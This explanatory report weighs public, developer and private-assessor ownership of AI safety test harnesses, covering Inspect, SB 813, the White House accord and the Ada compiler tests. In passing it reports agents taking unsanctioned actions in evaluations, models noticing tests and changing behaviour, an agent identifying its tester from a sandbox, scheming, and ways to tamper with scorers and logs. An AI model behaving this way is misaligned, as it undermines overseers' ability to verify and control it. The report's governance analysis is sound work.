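# Who Should Own the Test Harnesses That Certify AI Systems as Safe

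## What a test harness is and what owning one means

A test harness is software that runs tests on a system, records what the system does and scores the result. In the wider sense that matters for certification, the harness also includes the tests and scoring rules. Engineers have long used harnesses to check compilers, browsers and network equipment. AI developers and outside evaluators now use them to check, for example, whether a model will delete files without permission or help someone build a weapon.

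Companies have begun to promise outside assessments of AI, and governments have begun to regulate those assessments. Six companies agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). California's SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). There is still no general safety certificate for frontier models, the most capable current AI systems.

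If AI safety certificates are introduced, whoever controls the test harness will have considerable influence over which systems pass. Some people want the tools to be open and publicly owned. Others would leave them with developers or private assessors. A third proposal would divide ownership so that everyone could inspect the software that runs the tests, while the tests themselves stayed hidden. Comparing these views requires knowing what there is to own.

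### One safety test from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes and fixes software on its customers' computers, and a buyer wants assurance that the agent won't do any damage. The assessment starts with a requirement, such as that the agent must not delete or alter any file outside the folder the user assigned to it.

Test writers turn that sentence into test items, the individual tasks the agent will face. Suppose they write 400. One might present a full disk and ask the agent to free some space, when the quickest solution is to erase a shared backup one folder up. The writers' choices already matter. If all 400 items concern disk space, the test will miss an agent that overwrites a colleague's settings while fixing a bug.

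The runner is the part of the harness that executes the items. It sends the instruction to the model, carries the model's commands to a computer, returns the computer's output, and repeats the cycle until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps or time. The limits affect the result, since an agent that may find and erase the backup when allowed 200 steps may stop before finding it when allowed only 20.

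All of this should happen in a sandbox, an isolated computer with dummy files, so that a failure harms nobody. Containment matters because a capable agent may act outside the test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

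The next component is the scorer. For the file rule, a short program is enough, since it only has to compare the disk before and after. If the requirement also says that the agent must give the user an honest account of what it did, grading that takes a human reader or, much more cheaply, a judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's answers. In a draft revision of their guidance, ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies behind most of the rules on certification, reason that when automated tools or AI alone carry out an assessment, the people who created the tool or are responsible for its use are indirectly performing the assessment (ISO/IEC, 2025). On that reading, a developer that supplies the judge model for its own product's test is helping to grade that product.

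The log records every instruction, command, output and score. Safety tests need a log because a broken harness can make a model look safe. An agent that crashes at the first step gets a perfect score because it deletes nothing, and only someone who reads the log will see that it did no work.

Then someone has to set a pass mark. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1 percent, and the agent fails 2 of the 400 items. The observed rate is 0.5 percent, so the agent passes. But the 400 items are only a sample of the situations the agent will meet. If they are random and independent, 2 failures in 400 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). If the rule requires 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, the same agent fails. Even an agent with no failures would need 299 items to pass under that rule, because 0.99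 must be raised to the 299th power to fall below 0.05. The pass mark therefore consists of a number and a rule for handling uncertainty, and whoever picks the rule can change the result.

A certificate requires more than a passing score. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish testing, which produces information about a product, from attestation, a statement that the product meets the requirement. Before anyone issues that statement, a person or body has to review the evidence and make a decision. The certificate must also make clear what it covers. ISO/IEC suggest that a programme's rules specify how much a product can change before it needs a new assessment, which is difficult for software that its developer may update every few weeks.

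Existing AI certificates cover something narrower than the safety of a frontier model. An organisation can have its AI management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes the rules for the bodies that issue the certificate. Because this certificate covers management, a company can hold one without anybody having tested its models' behaviour. AIUC-1 certification does include technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), whose firm sells AI assessments. General guidance on building certification programmes for AI systems is still being developed, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists the international draft as open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

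### Who does what in certification

Older industries divide this work among several kinds of organisation. People in the trade call the whole activity conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements, and they identify the main standards by number.

| Role | Task | Standard | In the example of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes and maintains the rules of the certification programme | ISO/IEC 17067 | Chooses the file rule and the 1 percent limit |
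| Testing laboratory | Runs the tests and reports the data | ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs the 400 items, hands over scores and log |
| Certification body | Reviews the evidence, decides, issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 | States that a given version of the agent meets the rule |
| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 | Examines the laboratory and the certifier, never the agent |

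Unlike the other three, ISO/IEC 17067 offers guidance and imposes no requirements, so it does not force a scheme owner to keep these roles apart. ISO/IEC expressly allow a certification body to own the scheme under which it certifies. The chain of checking also has to stop somewhere. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance, and that the outside check on them is peer assessment, in which similar bodies examine one another.

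Strictly speaking, certification has to come from a third party, someone who is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A manufacturer's own statement is a declaration. It is still a declaration if the manufacturer hires an external body that acts for it and under its control, because ISO/IEC count that body's work as the provider's own. Writers on AI sometimes use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would allow assessors from another department of the same company.

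### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Owning a test harness involves at least seven separate rights, and different parties can hold them.

Owning a test harness can include the right to read its tests. Anyone can read the code of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source runner, but a hidden test works only as long as developers cannot see its items. There is a precedent for this secrecy in ISO/IEC, which lets scheme owners keep confidential the details of their spot checks on assessors' work, because an assessor who knows which files the owner will recheck can be careful only with those.

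The right to run the tests matters most when the result has consequences. As Carnahan and Phelps describe, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission calls for independent third-party testing of children's products, even though a toy maker can run the same tests in its own workshop.

The scheme owner normally has the right to change the tests and also decides how long everyone has to adapt to a new version. An open-source licence lets anyone change a copy of a harness, but only whoever maintains the official version, the one whose results a buyer or regulator accepts, has the right to change it.

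Current American proposals for AI oversight disagree about who should set the pass mark. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, fathomai compares three of them from the standpoint of SB 813's sponsor, which has a stake in the matter. Anthropic's proposal and another called GAAIA would have CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, set the safety outcomes that developers must reach. OpenAI's would have CAISI set only the audit method, leaving someone else to decide how safe is safe enough.

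A regulator can keep the rules and hand over the right to grant the mark, as the United States does with radio equipment. Transmitters sold there need a certificate, which private certification bodies issue with the approval of the Federal Communications Commission. These bodies must also later recheck samples of products and send the commission a yearly report.

Publishing the results is another separate right. A scheme may keep a public directory of the products it has certified, but a reader cannot tell whether an absent product failed or never applied. Desai argues that an evaluator needs the freedom to report unfavourable findings, and a contract with the developer can easily take that freedom away.

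The last right is the right to withdraw access, which both scheme owners and developers hold. A scheme owner can shut a company out of the tests or the mark, so ISO/IEC advise owners to study competition law and to admit every business on equal terms, though they don't consider a transparent fee discriminatory. A developer can also deny an assessor access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit, but without a law or a binding contract, the developer can end that access at any time. An assessor that owns the entire harness may therefore have no model to test.

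Public bodies often hold only some of the rights that make up ownership. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. They found that almost every evaluation body was set up without the power to act on its findings. Such a body may own an excellent harness, but a developer can still release a model that does badly on it.

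### Why safety tests are harder to own neutrally

Much of the evidence on who should own test tools comes from software standards, which use different kinds of tests from those that certify AI systems as safe. A conformance test checks one product against a written specification. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, the standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test whether it does. An interoperability test checks whether independently built products work together, such as one firm's plug and another firm's socket. Neither test guarantees safety. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a plug can appear to fit its outlet and still increase the risk of fire or shock.

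A safety test is meant to determine whether a product will cause harm, but no document lists all the ways it might. Carnahan and Phelps warn against judging a coffee pot by a standard that covers the electrical safety of its cord but not its heating element. An engineer can take a coffee pot apart, list the parts that carry current and notice the gap. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of hazards for a general-purpose AI system, because its developer cannot foresee all its uses.

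ISO/IEC guidance calls for requirements in objective, specific and unambiguous wording, yet it also accepts "safe to use" as an example of a general requirement. To judge whether a system meets that requirement, somebody has to choose which situations to test, and those choices become a working definition of "safe". The coding agent's file rule was precise enough, but the buyer wanted an agent that does no damage. An agent that left every file alone but emailed the customer's passwords to a stranger would pass.

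AI assessment has the same problem. Kim and colleagues observe that many approaches lack concrete standards for judging a system. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators mostly test the model in controlled settings, although its effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards. They are arguing for their own kind of certification programme, which looks at outcomes. Their objection holds even if one rejects that programme, because an accurate finding about a model can leave open whether the finished product is safe.

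This is the main limit on every comparison with software standards. A company that thinks a browser test is wrong can argue that it contradicts the specification, but a company that objects to a safety test often has no such text to appeal to. The owner of the safety tests therefore holds some of the power that specification writers hold in software. The difference is one of degree, since software specifications also have gaps that test writers fill, and a narrow safety rule like the one about files can be as exact as a network protocol. Lessons from software will apply less as the claim on the certificate gets broader.

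### Capture, gaming and rigor

This report compares the forms of ownership on three measures. The first is capture, which occurs when a test or its overseer serves the companies being tested, or one of them, instead of the people who rely on the result. Capture can happen without a bribe. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sees a conflict of interest in developers picking their own auditors, since an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. A rival can also capture a test, for instance by adding items that its own agent handles well.

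Gaming means raising a test result without improving the property the test is meant to measure. If the 400 items leak into the coding agent's training data, which evaluators call contamination, the agent may learn to spare the backups only in those 400 stories. Gaming can also happen without the developer intending it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so the score may not reflect how they behave outside the test.

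Rigor is how accurately and repeatably a test measures what it claims to measure. A second laboratory testing the same agent with the same harness should reach the same verdict, and that verdict should match how the agent behaves in actual use. The test that let an agent get a perfect score by crashing lacked rigor, even if everyone involved was honest.

The three can conflict. Hiding the 400 items makes them harder to game, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing that a competitor wrote half of them.

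## The case for open tools in public hands

Supporters of open tools argue that when a company's product fails a secret test, customers can't tell whether the product or the test was at fault, and when it passes, they have to trust whoever ran the test. Supporters want a public body to write the harness, or pay for one, and then let anybody read, run and correct it.

The best-developed example is Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. Its lead developer, Allaire (2024), argued in *Case study* that openness lets independent researchers check the institute's methods and results, and that contributions from many users keep the platform from serving "the narrow interests of a single organisation". He was describing his own project, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight, but each of his reasons can be checked separately.

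Anyone who has the harness can repeat a result. This matters for AI because an agent's score can change with its tools, time limit or the wording of its instructions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, want evaluation reports to document the system version, environment, task and criteria for success, among other things. An open harness contains much of this information in its code, which other laboratories can read without asking for it.

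Openness also exposes errors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), a version of Inspect dated 6 October 2026 fixed two scorers that had been giving perfect marks by mistake. Both tidy up the expected answer before comparing it with the model's, and they gave full marks when the tidying left nothing. Three weeks later the maintainers closed a gap that had let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. These are serious faults in a safety harness. Because the repairs are listed publicly, any laboratory that relied on the faulty scorers can look up the fix and rerun its tests, though the list can't show how many faults remain or whether a closed tool has fewer.

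If one AI company owned the harness behind a certificate, a smaller competitor would need that company's permission to enter the market. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) carries the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company that distrusts the institute can therefore still run the institute's tests.

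The experience of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, supports the argument about cost. Apollo had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples on it, but it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it wrote that problems such as secure sandboxes are "better solved collectively" and that moving its tests into its partners' frameworks had been painful. Apollo switched even though it expected to lose control over the design, a tool that fitted its needs closely, and the ability to add features quickly, which makes its decision stronger evidence than praise from a supporter.

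TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* quoted Deborah Raji, a Mozilla research fellow, who called Inspect a "testament to the power of public investment" in tools for AI accountability.

The remaining argument, a legal one, is that people who must obey a rule should be able to read it. If a regulator accepts results from only one harness, that harness's code helps determine who may sell a product, which on this view makes the code part of the rule.

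### How Inspect works

Inspect provides components that evaluators use to build tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide illustrates agent testing with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden on a Linux computer.

The test begins with a dataset, which is essentially a table. Each row contains the description of one challenge (the input), the secret string (the target), and any extra files for the challenge.

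The solver is the software that gets an answer out of the model. For a quiz question, it may only send the question and collect the reply. The capture-the-flag exercise needs an agent that can go through many rounds of commands and replies. In the institute's example, the evaluator gives the agent one tool for shell commands and another for Python code, allows three attempts, and caps the exercise at 30 messages. Inspect can also run a finished product such as Claude Code in place of its own agent, which is an advantage for certification because customers buy the product rather than the bare model.

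Inspect runs commands in a sandbox because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, they come straight from the agent under test. The sandbox here is a Docker container, which isolates part of the evaluator's machine. A sandbox can still leak information. In April 2026, the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that an agent had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

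When the agent submits its answer, the scorer checks whether it contains the secret string. Free-text answers need more judgement, so Inspect can use a model to grade them. By default, one of its standard scorers has the model being tested grade its own answers unless the evaluator names another judge. That may do for a quick experiment, but it would make a safety certificate worthless. The institute discloses this default in its guide, so a buyer can at least know to ask which model did the grading.

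Finally, Inspect writes a log that records what happened on each task, the model, the settings and any error, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide. A single command extracts the complete configuration from a log into a file, which a second laboratory can feed back into Inspect to run the test again. The second run uses the same settings but may produce different answers, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The second laboratory also needs access to the model and the test items, which an open-source licence for the runner does not provide.

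Test writers could build the coding agent's file test from the same parts, using the 400 tasks as the dataset and the disk comparison as the scorer.

### Who maintains it and who uses it

Inspect has an open licence and much of its funding is public, but civil servants don't do all the work. The UK AI Security Institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded. Anthropic has also handed its testing tool Petri to Meridian. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect's core software.

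A different team maintains Inspect Evals, the companion collection of ready-made tests. Jay, its head of technology and standards, describes it as the work of Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit under contract to the institute. The collection has grown to more than 200 tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour, most of them public benchmarks. Jay also advises people who publish a test to consider beforehand whether they would mind AI companies training on it.

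By 2026 Inspect's users included other governments' institutions and Apollo, which now builds all its new evaluations on it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete unaided, has built its own open-source platform on Inspect. A METR staff member called Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations. This good record shows that experts find Inspect useful for research, but it would take more to show that its results could support a certificate.

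Running serious tests takes more than a framework, and on 18 June 2026 the institute published an engineering playbook that describes the rest. The playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework itself.
- Isolate matches the strength of the sandbox to the danger of the work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control what they cost.
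- Run is the platform on which researchers work, with its machines and data.
- Scale deals with hosting the largest open-weight models, those whose developers let anyone download them.

The institute has released and linked to code for some layers, while others come as instructions without software. It has since released two more open tools: optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did.

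Other governments have also published toolkits. NIST's Dioptra measures how well models withstand attack. Singapore's Moonshot, released in 2024, combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Neither has attracted a community of assessors comparable to Inspect's.

### Confirming which tool ran

Publishing a test harness doesn't prove that a reported score came from it. A developer could download Inspect, loosen the scorer, run the altered copy and report the outcome as an Inspect result. Some supporters of openness therefore also want outsiders to be able to confirm that the published harness produced the published score, on the same model that customers get.

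The idea comes from reproducible builds in ordinary software, where two people who compile the same source code in the same way get identical files. Each then computes a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. If an outsider compiles the published code and gets the same hash as the vendor's program, the outsider knows that the program came from that code.

Anyone can check the runner by hashing a published version of Inspect, but the model is harder to check because a developer can change the system behind a product name without telling anyone. The model that passed in March may differ from the one on sale in June. One proposal is for developers to publish a hash with every version they deploy and to offer a mode in which the same input always gives the same output. An assessor could then replay a test and compare the answers word for word. Most AI services don't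 work that way now, partly because they process many customers' requests together, which can introduce tiny numerical differences that change the text.

The log also needs protection. Inspect lets a reviewer correct a score after the run and records who changed it and why. But the institute's guide also shows users how to load a log, edit it and save it, and anyone who has the file can do this without recording a reason. The edit history is therefore useful for tracking corrections among honest colleagues, but outsiders can't rely on it to detect tampering. A stronger method would run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can sign a statement about which code it ran and what results it produced.

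Test tools can be open even if the model is secret. The developer could deposit a copy of the model with a third party, to be released at an agreed later date when the model no longer poses a special risk. Until then, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. Such proofs take a lot of computing power for large models.

All these methods show that a run took place as described. A developer could still run the test ten times and publish only the best run, unless it had to register each run beforehand.

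### Public access to rules with legal force

The legal argument is strongest in European product law. EU laws often state a general requirement and leave the details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Yet the standards bodies claim copyright in the text and usually charge for copies.

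In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for four of these standards, three on toys and one on a test for the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. The judges reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the commercial harm.

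The case concerned documents that the Commission already held, so the ruling does not require everything behind a certificate to be open. The judges did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, and nobody had asked them about test software.

The principle could still matter for AI, because the EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. They released their first draft for public comment, on quality management, that October. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

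If a future standard required systems to pass "appropriate tests", and every regulator in practice accepted only the same private harness, a company could read the whole standard and still not know what it had to pass. Supporters of open tools can fairly argue that the court's reasoning should then cover the scoring rules and the pass mark. The argument is weaker for individual test items, because schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper sealed, and few people consider that a form of secret law.

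### The precedent of Ada

The US Defense Department once owned the kind of test kit that supporters of public tools have in mind. In the 1970s it was paying for software in hundreds of programming languages, so it commissioned a new one, Ada, to replace most of them. The plan depended on compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a particular machine. If each vendor's compiler handled Ada differently, the department would in effect have many languages again.

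The department's Ada Joint Program Office took charge of a common set of tests, the Ada Compiler Validation Capability. A contractor, SofTech, began writing them around 1980. Each test's file name identified the section of the language's reference manual that it covered. C45210A.ADA, for instance, tested section 4.5.2, on comparing values. Some tests were correct programs that a compiler had to handle properly, and others contained deliberate mistakes that it had to reject. Since nobody could test every combination of features, the writers chose some combinations with Latin squares, grids that spread a limited number of tests evenly over the possibilities.

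If a vendor thought a test was based on a misreading of the manual, it could take the question to a dedicated review body, and both sides could argue from the manual's text.

When Ada use was at its height, from 1985 to 1993, vendors could take their compilers to five validation facilities in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, so the office didn't do all the testing itself. A certificate applied to a particular compiler on particular machines, and it expired. To keep its product on the validated list, a vendor had to pass a newer edition of the tests.

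Demand fell as the military used Ada less. Several facilities closed or passed their duties on, the Defense Department dropped its requirement to use Ada in 1997, and the Ada Joint Program Office closed in 1998. But vendors still wanted to show that their compilers conformed, and an association of Ada vendors sponsored the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite, which replaced the government's suite. The tests remain public, and the source code of GCC, a widely used free compiler, includes a copy.

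The Ada compiler tests partly support the case for public ownership. A government owned the tests, several laboratories applied them, and no vendor could shut out a rival. The suite remained in use after the office that ran it closed, but it passed from public control to a body funded by the tested companies. Even at its best, the programme gave little assurance of safety. Certificates under the successor scheme carry a warning that a compiler may pass and still depart from the standard in ways the tests don't catch.

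### Slow governments and lapsed funding

Inspect has developed quickly under public ownership, although critics expect governments to be slow. Apollo shared that worry before its trial, but found that Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features by the next morning. Development has stayed fast, with eleven versions in October 2026 alone. For a certification programme, frequent changes would be more of a problem than slowness, because it would need to stay on one version long enough for companies to prepare, while deciding which urgent repairs couldn't wait.

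Changing government priorities are a harder problem. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security, and away from bias. The United States renamed its institute a few months later. Work on Inspect continued through the change, which suggests that the test runner can survive a shift in priorities. The tests themselves are less secure, because a minister who can redirect an institute can also change what it tests for. The MIT licence lets others continue any work a government drops, but they can't make a regulator accept the results.

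Funding for Inspect Evals has already fallen short once. In a funding appeal in autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact said it had asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff on the project, but budget limits and a new requirement to cover value-added tax reduced that to 1.2. It estimated that it would have at most two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed just to answer contributors and fix bugs on time.

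The shortage affected people doing official work. Staff at the institute and at its US counterpart, CAISI, had reported tests that crashed, failed silently or changed their behaviour when other software was updated. Because users couldn't fully trust the collection, they were running their own quality checks and duplicating one another's effort. Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000 to bridge the gap and got it. One donor, Marius Hobbhahn, said a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions.

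So a public tool that two governments relied on needed private donations to keep up with its repairs. The core software has had similar help. A programmer who reported on his work through the grants site Manifund extended a two-month project to seven months and had 56 changes accepted across the Inspect family, including the score-editing feature. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists and made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, says that CAISI, the UK institute and the EU's AI Office all need outside expertise just to fulfil their basic mandates. A grant-maker has reason to stress the need for grants, but Arcadia's figures are consistent with this claim.

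Supporters can rightly answer that a private owner may also cut a budget, and that when it does, nobody else has the right to take over the code. The Ada tests show that others can take over a public suite. But AI test tools go out of date faster. Ada's manual went years between revisions, so an old copy of its tests stayed useful for a long time. In October 2026 Inspect's maintainers had to add or repair support for new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. A copy that nobody maintained would soon struggle to test the systems that most need a certificate.

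## The case for tools owned by developers and private assessors

One reason to leave test tools in private hands is that a company can charge for its tests, so it doesn't have to wait for a budget or a donor as Inspect Evals did. Supporters of private ownership disagree about who the owners should be. Some think developers should own the tests, because they know their systems best, and outsiders should check the work. Others want independent assessors to build their own tests and compete for customers.

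### Developers as owners

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, a member's own staff first test whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as giving someone substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test those too, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can support each step, but in the Forum's view they can't replace the internal work.

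The argument for this arrangement is that developers know their own systems better than outsiders do. Staff who have watched the coding agent through months of training may have noticed that it tidies up nearby folders at the end of long jobs, so they would write test items about long jobs. An outside assessor with three weeks and a general idea of how agents fail might never think to do so. Developers can also test a model during training, and they can test a version without safeguards to see the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. A company has good reason not to send that version to another firm.

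Buyers still need more than the developer's word. The Forum sorts outside assessments by their purpose, which also determines whose harness the assessor uses.

In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor examines the developer's own tests. The assessor may rerun all of them with the same prompts and scoring, but more often repeats only a few, typically those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. According to the Forum, this often reveals faults, such as bugs in the original test or scores that shift with small changes of wording. In a methodology review, the assessor examines the tests' design instead, and might notice that all 400 of the coding agent's items concern disk space. In a holistic review, the assessor checks the reasoning from the scores to the claim that the product is safe for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

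In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own methods. METR uses its own tasks to measure how well models do AI research unaided, and Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Other assessors attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum reports that such attacks often show that a model's safety training is shallow and that its harmful abilities can still be accessed.

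Developers also supplement their own teams with outsiders, such as biologists who write tests for internal use. That may improve the tests, but it gives the buyer no second opinion.

An assessor who only confirms the developer's work is likely to miss what the developer missed. The Forum also acknowledges that a methodology review misses bugs that appear only when the test runs, that the documents in a holistic review describe how safeguards should work rather than how they do, and that an exact replication may require trade secrets the developer won't share. It still recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer. It even accepts that a company's own staff can do some open-ended testing, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

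American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of its aircraft, partly because those employees knew the aircraft best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the 737 MAX disasters as a warning against too much self-certification, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

### Assessors as owners

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the assessing, under public supervision. They argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, and can't adapt as fast as the companies they would have to check. They also say that since governments will already be writing and enforcing the rules for AI, leaving the audits to private firms keeps any one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

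Ownership also gives an assessor a reason to invest in better tests. A firm that spends a year building a good test of whether agents deceive their users can charge for it as long as rivals can't copy it. Firms can specialise, as METR and Apollo have done. An assessor that owns its test items can also keep them from developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that it can't train its model to pass them.

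The argument about investment is stronger for test items and skills than for runners. Apollo and METR, two of the best-known specialists, both chose to build on Inspect, so they evidently saw little advantage in owning the runner.

The paper has more than 40 authors, and their employers include Apollo, METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, as well as Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813. Several of these organisations would gain work if governments adopted the proposal. But the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

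It is also frank about how little a cheap audit can establish. It defines four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Largely the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence from sampled areas | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
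| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to systems and records | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. At the end of 2025, level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and one of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones, and consider the top two levels not yet achievable. A typical level 1 finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but a buyer would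 be wrong to conclude from it that the model is safe.

Even level 1 would be expensive for a start-up. Desai warns that a process too costly for smaller developers would leave gaps across the market.

### What SB 813 leaves to the assessor

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, comes close to putting assessor ownership into law (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law has the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor with proven expertise in assessing risks and "identifying the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for that assessment". It can be a person, a partnership, an academic institution, a nonprofit or a corporation.

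Each applicant must submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies the IVO proposes using"; the state does not supply a harness. The agency can reject an applicant whose methods look poor, which gives it some influence over the tests. But applicants choose the tests, and the law does not require them to share their choices with rivals. Two IVOs could therefore test the same coding agent with different items and pass marks.

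Under the law, an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". This rules out a bonus for a pass, but an IVO may still hope that the company will hire it again next year. When the agency decides who qualifies as an IVO, it must also consider whether the applicant keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement and has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency still has to write the detailed requirements.

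An IVO can lose its designation for misleading the agency, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses, among other reasons. The law sets no fines, so revoking the designation is the main sanction.

Each year an IVO must send the agency and the legislature "summaries of the IVO's standards and methodologies" and report any changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

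The exception for public safety is easy to defend, because publishing some tests for dangerous knowledge would help people who want to misuse it. The exception for trade secrets protects the assessor's investment, which is the point of private ownership, but it also makes faults harder to find. An outsider could look up the two Inspect scorers that gave perfect marks by mistake, but a summary of an IVO's methods would be unlikely to reveal a similar bug. The annual report also doesn't have to include how many systems the IVO passed or failed.

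California's agency must also publish a notice that its criteria are not a "recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model". Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or operate AI in California. The incentive to hire one is mostly legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can show the court that it sought an outside opinion, but the plaintiff can still argue that the opinion was poor.

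The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for IVOs. It must first convene working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write the criteria for its own benefit, though the companies could still agree on criteria that are easy for all of them.

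A separate California measure, AB 1405, provides for a public registry of AI auditors. Customers can use a registry to find auditors, while designation under SB 813 is meant to help them judge which ones are good.

### The White House accord

The federal government has moved faster and asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment with internal controls, and have an internal team check that the controls work. Each is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

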